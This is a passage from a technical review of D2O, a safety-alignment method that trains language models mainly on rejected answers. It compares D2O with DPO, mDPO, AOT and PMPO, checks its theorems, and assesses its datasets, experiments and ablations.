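Duan and colleagues derive their averages from Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) proposed in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. GDC controls statistics of everything a model writes. A developer could require, for example, that all texts be about sports and that half of them mention a female character. Each requirement consists of a feature function $\phi_i(y)$, which is 1 if a text has the property and 0 if it does not, and a target for the average of that function. Of all the distributions that meet the targets, GDC chooses the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(p, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Khalifa and colleagues show that distributions of the following form come as close to it as one likes:

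$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(y)\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are chosen so that the averages equal their required values. In the four-answer example, suppose $\phi$ is 1 for the harmful answers C and D and 0 for the others, and the share of harmful answers must fall from 40 percent to 10 percent. The solution is $\lambda = -\log 6$, about −1.79, which gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.30, C 0.075 and D 0.025. C and D shrink in the same proportion because $\phi$ is 1 for both.

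The formula defines $p$ but gives no practical way to sample from it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a policy to approximate $p$ by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p, \pi)$. They draw texts from a proxy model, weight each text by how much more probable it is under $p$ than under the proxy, and train the policy on the weighted texts. When the policy is closer to $p$ than the proxy is, it replaces the proxy.

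Lemma 1 in Duan and colleagues' paper connects this framework to DPO. Their main text puts the average of a feature into the exponent, where Khalifa and colleagues have the feature of the individual text. The average is the same for every text and would cancel in the normalisation, leaving the reference model unchanged. The proof in their appendix uses a correct form and proceeds in four steps:

1. The target distribution is $p(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r^*(y)/\beta} / Z$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. This is GDC with the reward as its only feature and $\lambda = 1/\beta$.
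2. The score of a distribution $q$ is its average reward, $\phi(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r^*(y)]$, and the constraint is that the target must score higher than the negatives, $\phi(p) > \phi(\mu)$. The objective becomes to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p, \pi) - [\phi(p) - \phi(\mu)]$.
3. The KL term is zero when $\pi = p$. Solving for the reward gives DPO's formula, the implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z$.
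4. Substituting this into the difference of scores cancels $Z$ and leaves $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big]$.

By the lemma, the reward of a distribution is its average implicit reward. This follows from averaging DPO's formula, and GDC contributes little to it. In step 2, the target, the negatives and the true reward are all fixed, so the constraint cannot affect which policy minimises the objective. It starts to matter in step 4, when the policy replaces the unknown target. D2O also lacks a function that can score any answer as harmful or harmless, which is what protected against D in the GDC example.

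### A preference between two distributions

Theorem 1 applies the Bradley–Terry model to these average rewards. The probability that people prefer the policy's distribution to the undesired one is

$$p(\pi \succ \mu) = \sigma\big(r(\pi) - r(\mu)\big)$$

Taking the negative logarithm and estimating both averages from samples gives the D2O loss. With a single reference model and $\alpha = \beta$, this loss directly extends DPO. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same form without GDC in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*. Their method, mDPO, compares a preferred group of answers with a rejected group. They define a group's probability as the geometric mean of its members' probabilities, whose logarithm is the average of their log-probabilities. They wanted to train properties that no single answer can have, such as an even spread of digits when a model is asked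 repeatedly for a random digit.

The version with two reference models has a weaker foundation. For the policy's side, Duan and colleagues maximise reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{-})$, the usual reverse KL penalty, and obtain the usual logarithm. For the undesired side, they switch to the forward penalty $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{+}, \pi)$ and write that the reward follows "similarly". It does not. Setting the derivative of that objective to zero gives

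$$\pi(y) = \frac{\alpha\, \pi_{+}(y)}{c - r(y)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(y) = c - \alpha\, \frac{\pi_{+}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $c$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This reward contains a ratio of probabilities and no logarithm, so it does not lead to the second term of the D2O loss. The derivation also produces a different additive constant for each side, and Duan and colleagues drop both, although a constant inside the sigmoid changes the loss. Neither problem affects the main experiment, in which the original model served as both references and $\alpha$ equalled $\beta$.

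### The claimed upper bound on DPO

According to Theorem 1, the distribution-level preference is also an upper bound on the average preference between individual answers, when $\alpha = \beta$. Write $m(y, y')$ for the margin of one pair, an answer $y$ from the policy and a negative $y'$. The claim is

$$\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[m(y, y')]\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m(y, y'))\big]$$

The proof moves the average from inside the sigmoid to outside it. By Jensen's inequality, this is valid for a concave function, one whose curve bends downward. The sigmoid is concave only for positive arguments and bends upward for negative ones, so the inequality can fail. The following check does not come from the paper. It compares two anchors with one negative:

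| Margins of the two pairs | Sigmoid of the average | Average of the sigmoids | D2O loss | Average pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and 0 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 2.13 | 2.36 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.881 | 0.741 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| −4 and 12 | 0.982 | 0.509 | 0.02 | 2.01 |

The first row is a counterexample to the theorem. The inequality holds whenever all the margins are positive, as in the second row. With one reference model, every margin starts at zero and training is meant to raise it, so violations should be most common for prompts where the model has moved towards the negative.

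A similar inequality holds for the losses without any condition. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes in its analysis of DPO that the second derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)(1 - \sigma(m))$, which is positive everywhere. The function is therefore convex, so the D2O loss can never exceed the average of the pairwise losses for the same answers. Duan and colleagues also describe the averaged pairwise loss as "an upper bound of D2O loss" in an ablation in their appendix. The theorem becomes true if the average on its right-hand side is a geometric mean, which is 0.095 in the first row.

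This corrected bound guarantees little. A low pairwise loss implies a low D2O loss, but a low D2O loss is weak evidence about individual pairs. In the third row, one anchor has gained so much probability that the D2O loss doesn't reveal that the other has become less likely relative to the negative. D2O reduced harmfulness more than the pairwise loss did in Duan and colleagues' experiments, but the inequality cannot explain why.

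The number of anchors, $K$, determines how far D2O departs from DPO. With $K = 1$ and $\alpha = \beta$, the D2O loss is the DPO loss with a generated answer as the preferred one. As $K$ grows, the expected loss falls towards its value for the exact average. A finite sample therefore overestimates the distribution-level loss on average, even though its estimate of the average inside the sigmoid is unbiased. Wang and colleagues note this bias for mDPO and find it hard to remove from a sigmoid loss, but they derive an exact correction for a variant with a squared loss. In a simulation with the squared loss, the biased estimate approached the corrected one as the number of samples increased.

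### What averaging does to the gradient

The gradient of the D2O loss is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{D2O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x) - \alpha \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

As in DPO, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows, but here all the anchors share it. Duan and colleagues argue that this makes training robust to errors. If one anchor in eleven is harmful, it contributes only one eleventh of the upward push, whereas a mislabeled pair in DPO sends the whole update in the wrong direction.

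The comparison with DPO on human pairs is fair, but the dilution comes mostly from having several anchors, since the averaged pairwise loss on the same answers also divides each anchor's contribution by $K$. Unlike D2O, the pairwise loss weights each anchor separately. With margins of −4 and 0, the pairwise weights are 0.98 and 0.50, so the first anchor receives 66 percent of the upward push. D2O gives both anchors a weight of 0.88, so each receives half of the push.

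An anchor has a low margin when the policy has made it less probable. If the policy moved away from it because it was harmful, D2O does less to bring it back, which is the advantage Duan and colleagues describe. But if the anchor was a good answer that became less probable through spillover from the negative, D2O is also slower to restore it. The loss does not distinguish between these cases, so whether the shared weight helps depends on why anchors lose probability.

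### What the anchors do under each sampling source

The effect of the anchor term depends on where the anchors come from. The calculations here, like the check of the bound, are not in Duan and colleagues' paper. Suppose that both reference models are $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and that the anchors come from a distribution $s$. Their average log-ratio is a difference of two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim s}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(s, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(s, \pi)$$

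**Anchors from the fixed reference model.** Here $s = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the first divergence is zero and the anchor term equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \pi)$, a forward KL penalty inside the sigmoid. This penalty has no effect on average at the first step, when the policy still equals the reference model. Later it pulls the policy back towards everything the reference model produces, including harmful answers.

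**Anchors from the reference model with a safety instruction.** Here $s$ is a different fixed distribution that produces fewer harmful answers. The first divergence is constant, so raising the anchor term means lowering $\mathrm{KL}(s, \pi)$. This is ordinary supervised training on answers generated with the safety instruction, and it starts changing the policy at the first step.

**Fresh anchors from the current policy.** Here $s = \pi$, and the samples stay fixed during the gradient computation. The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ under $\pi$ is zero, so the anchors' expected contribution to the gradient direction is close to zero. They still affect the weight, because the average log-ratio is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. As the policy moves away from the reference, this term increases the margin and shrinks every update. D2O then moves in the same direction as NPO, with an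 additional reduction in step size.

The four-answer example shows how much this matters. Let C be the negative and let $\alpha = \beta$. Each answer has its own logit, and training follows the expected update in very small steps until C's probability falls to 0.01. Suppose a safety instruction changes the reference model's probabilities to 0.50 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.01 for D.

| | A | B | C | D |
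|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Anchors from the reference model | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Anchors with a safety instruction | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Fresh anchors from the policy | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Reference anchors preserve the probability of the refusal, B, better than fresh anchors do, but they also preserve the probability of D. Only instructed anchors raise B's probability, and they leave D's lowest because D is rare among them.

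Duan and colleagues used instructions to generate most of their anchors before training, and replaced a few at increasingly long intervals. The anchor term in their experiments was therefore mostly supervised training on answers generated with instructions. This is consistent with their ablations, in which removing online sampling changed almost nothing but removing the instructions eliminated most of the reduction in harm.

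The same calculation bears on the last part of Theorem 1, which states that D2O implicitly includes a penalty based on the Jeffreys divergence when both reference models are the same. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two KL divergences:

$$D_J(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \pi)$$

Such a penalty would discourage the model from producing gibberish and from abandoning its old answers. Duan and colleagues infer it from the two penalties at the start of their derivation, but the final loss need not retain either one as a penalty.

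Anchors from the reference model supply the forward half of the claimed Jeffreys penalty, but the reverse half is much harder to find. With fresh anchors, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ enters the margin with a plus sign, so differentiating through the sampling would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. With the samples held fixed, a small reverse KL penalty remains, because groups of anchors that have lost probability receive slightly more weight. To first order, its strength is $\beta^2 \sigma(m)(1 - \sigma(m))/K$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 11$, that is at most 0.00023, while the coefficient on the negative starts at 0.05. The Jeffreys claim therefore holds for at best one of the penalty's two parts, and only for certain anchors.

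### Comparing whole distributions of rewards

D2O reduces the anchors to a single number, their average implicit reward. Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), which Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, compares the whole spread of rewards. Its goal is first-order stochastic dominance: the lowest rewards among preferred answers should exceed the lowest among rejected answers, the medians should be in the same order, and so on for every quantile. The program computes the log-ratio of each answer in a batch, sorts the preferred and the rejected answers separately, and matches them by rank:

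$$L_{\mathrm{AOT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)})}\Big)$$

Here $u_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest log-ratio among the preferred answers and $v_{(i)}$ the $i$-th smallest among the rejected ones. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For single numbers with a convex cost, matching by rank achieves that minimum.

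Two pairs show how the methods differ. Suppose the preferred answers have log-ratios of −1 and 3, their rejected partners have 0 and −2, and $\beta = 1$. DPO keeps the original pairs, the first of which is in the wrong order, and gives an average loss of 0.66. AOT matches answers by rank, −1 with −2 and 3 with 0, so both pairs are in the right order and the average loss is 0.18. D2O and mDPO average each side first, which gives 0.13. For groups of equal size, no pairing gives a lower loss than matching by rank, and because the loss is convex, averaging first never gives a higher loss than either. AOT can therefore detect some failures that an average hides, such as a few preferred answers that have become very improbable.

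AOT needs answers that people have labelled as good, a requirement that D2O was designed to avoid. It also ranks answers to different prompts against one another, whereas D2O and mDPO compare answers to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ in DPO's reward formula does not cancel across prompts, so the log-ratios that the unpaired version of AOT sorts are not quite rewards on a common scale. A second version, for paired data, avoids this problem by taking the log-ratio between the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair. It then compares the distribution of these values under the policy with their distribution under the reference model.

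Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, an open model, on a general preference dataset and scored it with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers:

| Method | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 17.1 |
| KTO | 24.9 |
| DPO | 27.4 |
| IPO | 27.7 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 |
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 |

AOT performed about as well as KTO and IPO, two other losses for preference data, on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Larger batches improved its score on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. This is expected of a method that estimates quantiles, but memory limited the batch to 35 samples per processor. AOT is now a standard option in TRL, a widely used training library, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page also recommends large batches. The test results show that comparing distributions can help in general,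 but not that it reduces harm.

In AOT, as in D2O, an answer affects the loss only through its log-ratio, not its content. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) applies optimal transport to the texts themselves. It measures the distance between two examples by comparing a safety-trained model's internal representations of them. It then weights the examples in a fine-tuning dataset so that the weighted set lies close to a small safe collection and far from a harmful one. An example can lose weight because it resembles known harmful text, even if it appears in no harmful dataset. However, the method only selects data for ordinary supervised training and does not lower the probability of harmful answers the model can already give.

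## What the D2O experiments found

D2O's case for discarding preferred answers depends on how many of them are harmful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. Duan and colleagues give the share of each kind of pair, alongside figures for the data behind Meta's Llama 2:

| Pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer safe, one unsafe | 37.24% | 18% |
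| Both safe | 15.68% | 47% |
| Both unsafe | 47.08% | 35% |

The way the dataset's makers collected answers helps explain this. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with 44,600 prompts, most of them written by language models to cover 19 categories of harm. The answers came from Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which Ji and colleagues deliberately used instead of ready-made chat models. When two of these Llama models answer a dangerous question, the preferred answer is often just the less harmful one.

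### How noisy the preferred answers are

Duan and colleagues also ran a toxicity classifier over the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF and in HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset from Anthropic. Their table lists 33.88 percent as toxic for HH-RLHF and 8.03 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF, but their appendix text swaps the two figures. The text is probably right. The classifier flagged 40.71 percent of all answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, so if it flagged only 8.03 percent of the preferred half, it must have flagged about 73 percent of the rejected half. That seems unlikely, because it flagged only 46.65 percent of the answers that people had labelled unsafe. A rate of 33.88 percent for the preferred half would put the rejected half at about 47.5 percent, close to the rate for answers labelled unsafe.

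A more recent audit points the same way. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini label every answer in 92,840 pairs from the two datasets:

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected answer safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Preferred safe and rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |

Estimates of how many preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe range from 34 percent, using the classifier, to 82 percent, using GPT-4o-mini. The human labels give at least 47 percent. These estimates use different versions of the dataset and different definitions of harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-judged the dataset's safety labels under another rubric and found that most changes concerned borderline answers, which used a neutral tone to give facts useful for causing harm.

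The audit supports Duan and colleagues' choice to keep only the negatives, at least for this dataset, where about 98 percent of the rejected answers are unsafe but fewer than one in five preferred answers is safe. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, annotators often rejected an answer for being unhelpful. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the rejected answer is a refusal to give out a senator's home address. Training with D2O on HH-RLHF's rejected answers would make such refusals rarer. D2O therefore needs rejected answers that are known to be unsafe, not just worse than the alternative.

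When both answers in a pair are unsafe, DPO can reinforce a dangerous answer even if the label is correct. Most theory of noisy preferences does not address this problem. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) cite estimates that more than a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy, and study what happens when annotators' choices flip at random or become uncertain. They prove that a model trained with DPO or a related loss still ranks new pairs almost perfectly if there are enough examples and the preferred and rejected ones are well separated.

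Relabelling has a similar limitation. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO as swapping the labels on the two answers when the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. This doesn't change the 47 percent of pairs with no safe answer.

### The set-up

Duan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Alpaca-7B, an early LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They repeated the main comparison on Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and had already been through preference training, and on Qwen2-1.5B. They trained on one pair for each of 14,016 prompts and kept another 1,582 prompts for testing. They generated 154,176 anchor samples, using eleven safety instructions per training prompt.

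The main comparisons are with three versions of DPO. DPO-Ori uses the human-labelled pairs for the same prompts. DPO-Full uses all 297,394 training pairs in the dataset. DPO-Semi keeps the human-labelled negatives but replaces the preferred answers with D2O's generated ones.

The scores need some explanation:

- Harmfulness is the average output of a cost model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels. Lower is better. Ji and colleagues found with their own cost model that zero lay close to the line human raters drew between safe and unsafe.
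- Helpfulness comes from a companion reward model trained on the same dataset. Higher is better.
- Win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 rated the model's answer above Alpaca's. The instructions told GPT-4 to put harmlessness first.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, included to detect lost ability.

### Results on Alpaca-7B

| Model | Answers it learned to favour | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate | MMLU |
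|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | – | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.61 |
| Gradient ascent | TruthfulQA, as a counterweight | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.13 | 38.63 |
| DPO-Ori | human-preferred | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.43 | 38.61 |
| DPO-Full | human-preferred, 21 times as many pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.20 | 37.76 |
| DPO-Semi | generated with instructions | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40 | 38.64 |
| D2O | generated with instructions | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82 | 38.66 |

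D2O produced the least harmful outputs and had the highest win rate, and its MMLU score did not fall. It beat DPO-Full using a small fraction of the human labels.

The comparison between DPO-Ori and DPO-Semi is the best evidence that the preferred answers were the problem. Replacing those answers lowered harmfulness by almost two points and brought helpfulness back nearly to Alpaca's level. The human-labelled negatives mattered too. When Duan and colleagues trained another version of DPO on pairs of generated answers, with GPT-3.5 choosing the less harmful one, its harmfulness got only as low as −0.73.

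Gradient ascent is a weak baseline here because it seems to have barely changed the model. Duan and colleagues describe the result as catastrophic unlearning, but the model kept its MMLU score, which a collapsed model would not do. It may have changed so little because they balanced the ascent with ordinary training on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

Ties do not count as wins, so a model can have a low win rate without losing often. The version of D2O trained without safety instructions won only 21.81 percent of its comparisons with Alpaca, but GPT-4 rated 80.22 percent of its answers as better than or equal to Alpaca's. It therefore won and lost about equally often and tied on most prompts.

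D2O's weak point is a 1.31 drop in helpfulness. Some loss is expected from a model that stops answering dangerous questions, since this reward model seems to score compliance highly. For example, a model fine-tuned on the rejected answers scored −10.72, better than Alpaca. But DPO-Semi lost almost no helpfulness. D2O scored 1.30 better than DPO-Semi on harmfulness and 1.29 worse on helpfulness, which looks more like a trade-off than a clear improvement. Two general reward models did score D2O higher than DPO-Semi, at −1.37 versus −1.91 and 2.24 versus 2.12.

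Two college students also rated answers from Alpaca, DPO-Full and D2O to 200 test prompts, without knowing which model had written them. They scored harmlessness and helpfulness from 1 to 3 and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92). They rated D2O the most harmless and about as helpful as DPO-Full. Their ratings are useful support because they don't depend on a model trained on the dataset. However, the students didn't rate DPO-Semi, so the comparison can't separate the effect of D2O's loss from that of its anchors.

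In one published example, when asked how to bug a roommate's laptop for blackmail, DPO-Full gave a disclaimer about illegal activity and then recommended a monitoring program, while D2O refused. D2O also refused to name the most obscene word, and that refusal is at least debatable. None of the scores measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much it contributed. Duan and colleagues removed four parts of D2O in turn. The last column is the share of D2O's total reduction in harmfulness, 5.63 points, that remained:

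| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate | Reduction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82 | 100% |
| Without online sampling | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.80 | 99% |
| Without the distributional loss (DPO-Semi) | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40 | 77% |
| Without generated samples | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.32 | 40% |
| Without safety instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.81 | 5% |

The safety instructions matter most. Without them, D2O was hardly safer than the model it started from and worse than the version with no anchors. Alpaca's ordinary answers to these prompts are harmful on average, so using them as anchors pulled the model back towards the harm that the negatives pushed it away from. Averaging over several anchors can reduce the effect of one harmful answer, but it doesn't help when most of them are harmful.

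Without the generated samples, the D2O loss is the NPO loss up to a constant factor, so that row is also a comparison between D2O and NPO, and D2O does much better. Training on the negatives alone gives some of the reduction in harm, but most of it also requires good anchors.

The row without online sampling shows little about the effect of fresh anchors. Sampling began after 200 steps and then happened at intervals that kept doubling. The single epoch lasted 438 steps (14,016 prompts in batches of 32), enough for about eight rounds, each replacing two anchors per negative in the batch. The near-zero gradient of on-policy anchors therefore had little opportunity to affect the results.

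DPO-Semi uses the same data as D2O, so comparing them is meant to isolate the effect of the distributional loss. The comparison is not quite clean, because DPO trained for three epochs and D2O for one. The results for different values of $K$ are also puzzling. With one anchor, D2O reduces to DPO, so it should behave much like DPO-Semi. But Duan and colleagues report that D2O with few anchors had considerably worse helpfulness, while DPO-Semi had better helpfulness than the full method, so something besides the averaging must differ between D2O and DPO-Semi.

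A cleaner test in the appendix combines D2O's anchors with the averaged pairwise loss. It produced a harmfulness of −3.39 and a win rate of 58.72 percent. On this evidence, averaging inside the sigmoid accounts for 0.88 of the 5.63 points, or about 16 percent.

Even that estimate is doubtful, because the appendix reports exactly the same harmfulness, helpfulness and general reward (−3.39, −13.39 and −1.40) for a different experiment, in which both reference models were slowly updated toward the policy. Two different methods are unlikely to agree to two decimals on three scores, so one row is probably a copying error. The appendix also gives the same MMLU score, 38.53, for IPO on Alpaca-7B and on Qwen2-1.5B, although every other Qwen2 model scores above 50.

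Other results suggest that an effect of this size could come from the settings or from chance:

| D2O setting | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.05$ | −6.22 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.1$ (main experiment) | −4.27 |
| $\alpha = 0.15$, $\beta = 0.15$ | −2.25 |

Halving $\beta$ changed harmfulness by 1.95, more than the difference between D2O and DPO-Semi. The ranking of the two losses depends on the choice of weights, since D2O was more harmful than DPO-Semi when both weights were 0.15. Duan and colleagues chose 0.1 for both because it gave the best general reward, and they also tuned DPO over three values of $\beta$, so the choice was not unfair.

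The experiments with moving reference models hint at how much the results vary by chance. In one, the reference for the negatives moved towards the policy every 100 steps, with a decay rate of 0.992. If that rate has its usual meaning, the reference moved only about 3 percent of the way by the end of training. That should have made almost no difference, yet harmfulness rose from −4.27 to −3.90. The tables give one figure per method with no error bars, so a gap of 0.88 between two losses is hard to tell from ordinary variation between runs.

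### The number of anchors and its cost

With instructions, D2O generally improved with more anchors. Duan and colleagues found that even a single anchor reduced harmfulness more than DPO did, which again suggests that the anchors' content matters, since there is nothing to average at $K = 1$. Performance peaked at $K = 9$, where D2O surpassed DPO-Full on both harmfulness and helpfulness. Without instructions, helpfulness kept rising with $K$, but harmlessness was lowest at $K = 5$.

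These anchors replace human labour with computation. The 154,176 answers, at up to 512 tokens each, could total 79 million tokens, all generated before the main training. D2O then processes twelve answers per prompt, compared with two for DPO. Because D2O trained for one epoch and DPO for three, D2O processed about twice as many answers in total as DPO-Ori. Its training took about an hour and a half on eight A100 processors, compared with four hours for DPO-Full. That is a short time for a 7-billion-parameter model, but sampling takes more computation with larger models and longer answers. Duan and colleagues also did little sampling during training because of the time it takes.

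### Phi-3-mini and Qwen2

The other two models began at opposite ends of the harmfulness scale. The table includes plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers and uses no negatives:

| | Phi-3: harmfulness | Phi-3: helpfulness | Phi-3: win rate | Qwen2: harmfulness | Qwen2: helpfulness | Qwen2: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −14.93 | −4.02 | – | 5.61 | −1.18 | – |
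| SFT on human-preferred answers | 0.96 | −0.71 | 2.09 | 2.40 | −1.51 | 25.60 |
| SFT on self-generated answers | −15.50 | −0.80 | 6.51 | −0.71 | −2.50 | 31.98 |
| DPO | −14.64 | −5.10 | 4.36 | 4.30 | −1.70 | 15.32 |
| D2O | −15.13 | −2.16 | 4.93 | −3.81 | −1.47 | 38.27 |

Phi-3-mini was already safe, and fine-tuning it on the human-preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF made it far more harmful, raising its harmfulness score from −14.93 to 0.96. DPO on the same data did much less damage, perhaps because its learning rate was a hundred times lower.

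D2O clearly won on Qwen2. On Phi-3-mini, fine-tuning on self-generated answers did better than D2O on harmfulness, helpfulness, win rate and both general rewards, and lost only 0.2 points on MMLU. Pushing down human-labelled negatives therefore had no measurable benefit on these scores for Phi-3-mini. One likely reason is that the model already rarely gave such answers. The same fine-tuning had cut Alpaca's MMLU score from 38.61 to 27.03, so it isn't a safe substitute for D2O on every model.

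The results for these two models do not include DPO-Semi, so the evidence for the distributional loss, as distinct from the anchors, comes only from Alpaca-7B.

### How far the results carry

The harmfulness score is partly circular because the cost model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's labels, D2O was trained on negatives chosen by those labels, and the test prompts come from the same dataset. The cost model was also right on only 70.44 percent of test comparisons. One of the general reward models, meant as an outside check, was also trained on data that included this dataset, according to the appendix. GPT-4 and the two students are more independent and favoured D2O, so the reduction in harm on these prompts is probably real. The experiments did not test other kinds of prompt or deliberate attempts to get around safety training.

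The choice of models also limits what the experiments show. All three were small even in 2024, when Duan and colleagues published the work, and the leading models of 2026 go through far more safety training before release. Of the three, Phi-3-mini is closest to the leading models in safety training, and D2O helped it least.

There appears to be no independent replication of D2O from 2025 or 2026, and no direct comparison with newer methods. Meanwhile, filtering the data has become a practical and easier remedy for noisy preferred answers. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, then trained with DPO. This filter discards 84 percent of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, including many unsafe answers that D2O could still use as negatives. Comparing D2O trained on all those negatives with DPO trained on the filtered pairs would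 show whether the discarded answers are worth keeping.

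## Learning from rejected answers alone: PMPO

D2O preserves useful answers by training the model on samples of them. A KL penalty can have a similar effect without those samples. In *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) derived such a penalty by starting from the distribution they wanted the model to reach and working back to a loss. Their method, PMPO, comes from Google DeepMind and can learn from accepted answers, rejected answers or both. The name stands for preference-based MPO, and MPO is one of the team's earlier reinforcement learning algorithms.

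### From a target distribution to a loss

Suppose each answer has a probability $p(S \mid y)$ of succeeding and a probability $p(S' \mid y) = 1 - p(S \mid y)$ of failing. In the four-answer example, A and B always succeed and C and D always fail. The goal is a policy whose answers succeed as often as possible. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between choosing a better target distribution and fitting the policy to it. For one prompt, the derivation goes as follows:

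1. The target $q$ is the reference model conditioned on success. By Bayes' rule, $q(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p(S \mid y)/(1 - f)$, where $f$ is the reference model's failure rate. In the example $f$ is 0.40, so $q$ gives A a probability of 0.67 and B 0.33.
2. Fitting the policy to $q$ means maximising $\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log \pi(y)]$. With accepted answers sampled from the reference model, this is ordinary supervised training.
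3. Developers who have only rejected answers can replace $p(S \mid y)$ with $1 - p(S' \mid y)$, which splits the average in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log \pi] = \frac{1}{1-f}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log \pi] - f\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log \pi]\Big)$$

4. Here $\mu$ is the reference model conditioned on failure, with a weight of 0.75 on C and 0.25 on D. The average over $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \pi)$ plus a constant.
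5. Dropping the constant and dividing by $f/(1-f)$ gives the objective to maximise:

$$J_{\mathrm{reject}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log \pi(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \pi), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{f}$$

The term with $\mu$ is gradient ascent. The forward KL term keeps the probabilities of the other answers from drifting, and the derivation determines both its direction and its strength. The strength varies by prompt. The more often the reference model fails, the weaker the KL penalty should be, because more of the reference model's probability has to be removed. Abdolmaleki and colleagues simplify this by using a single $\beta$ for all prompts, which developers tune.

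Accepted and rejected answers give two estimates of the same quantity, so PMPO can mix them with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$J = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{accepted}}[\log \pi] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{rejected}}[\log \pi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \pi)$$

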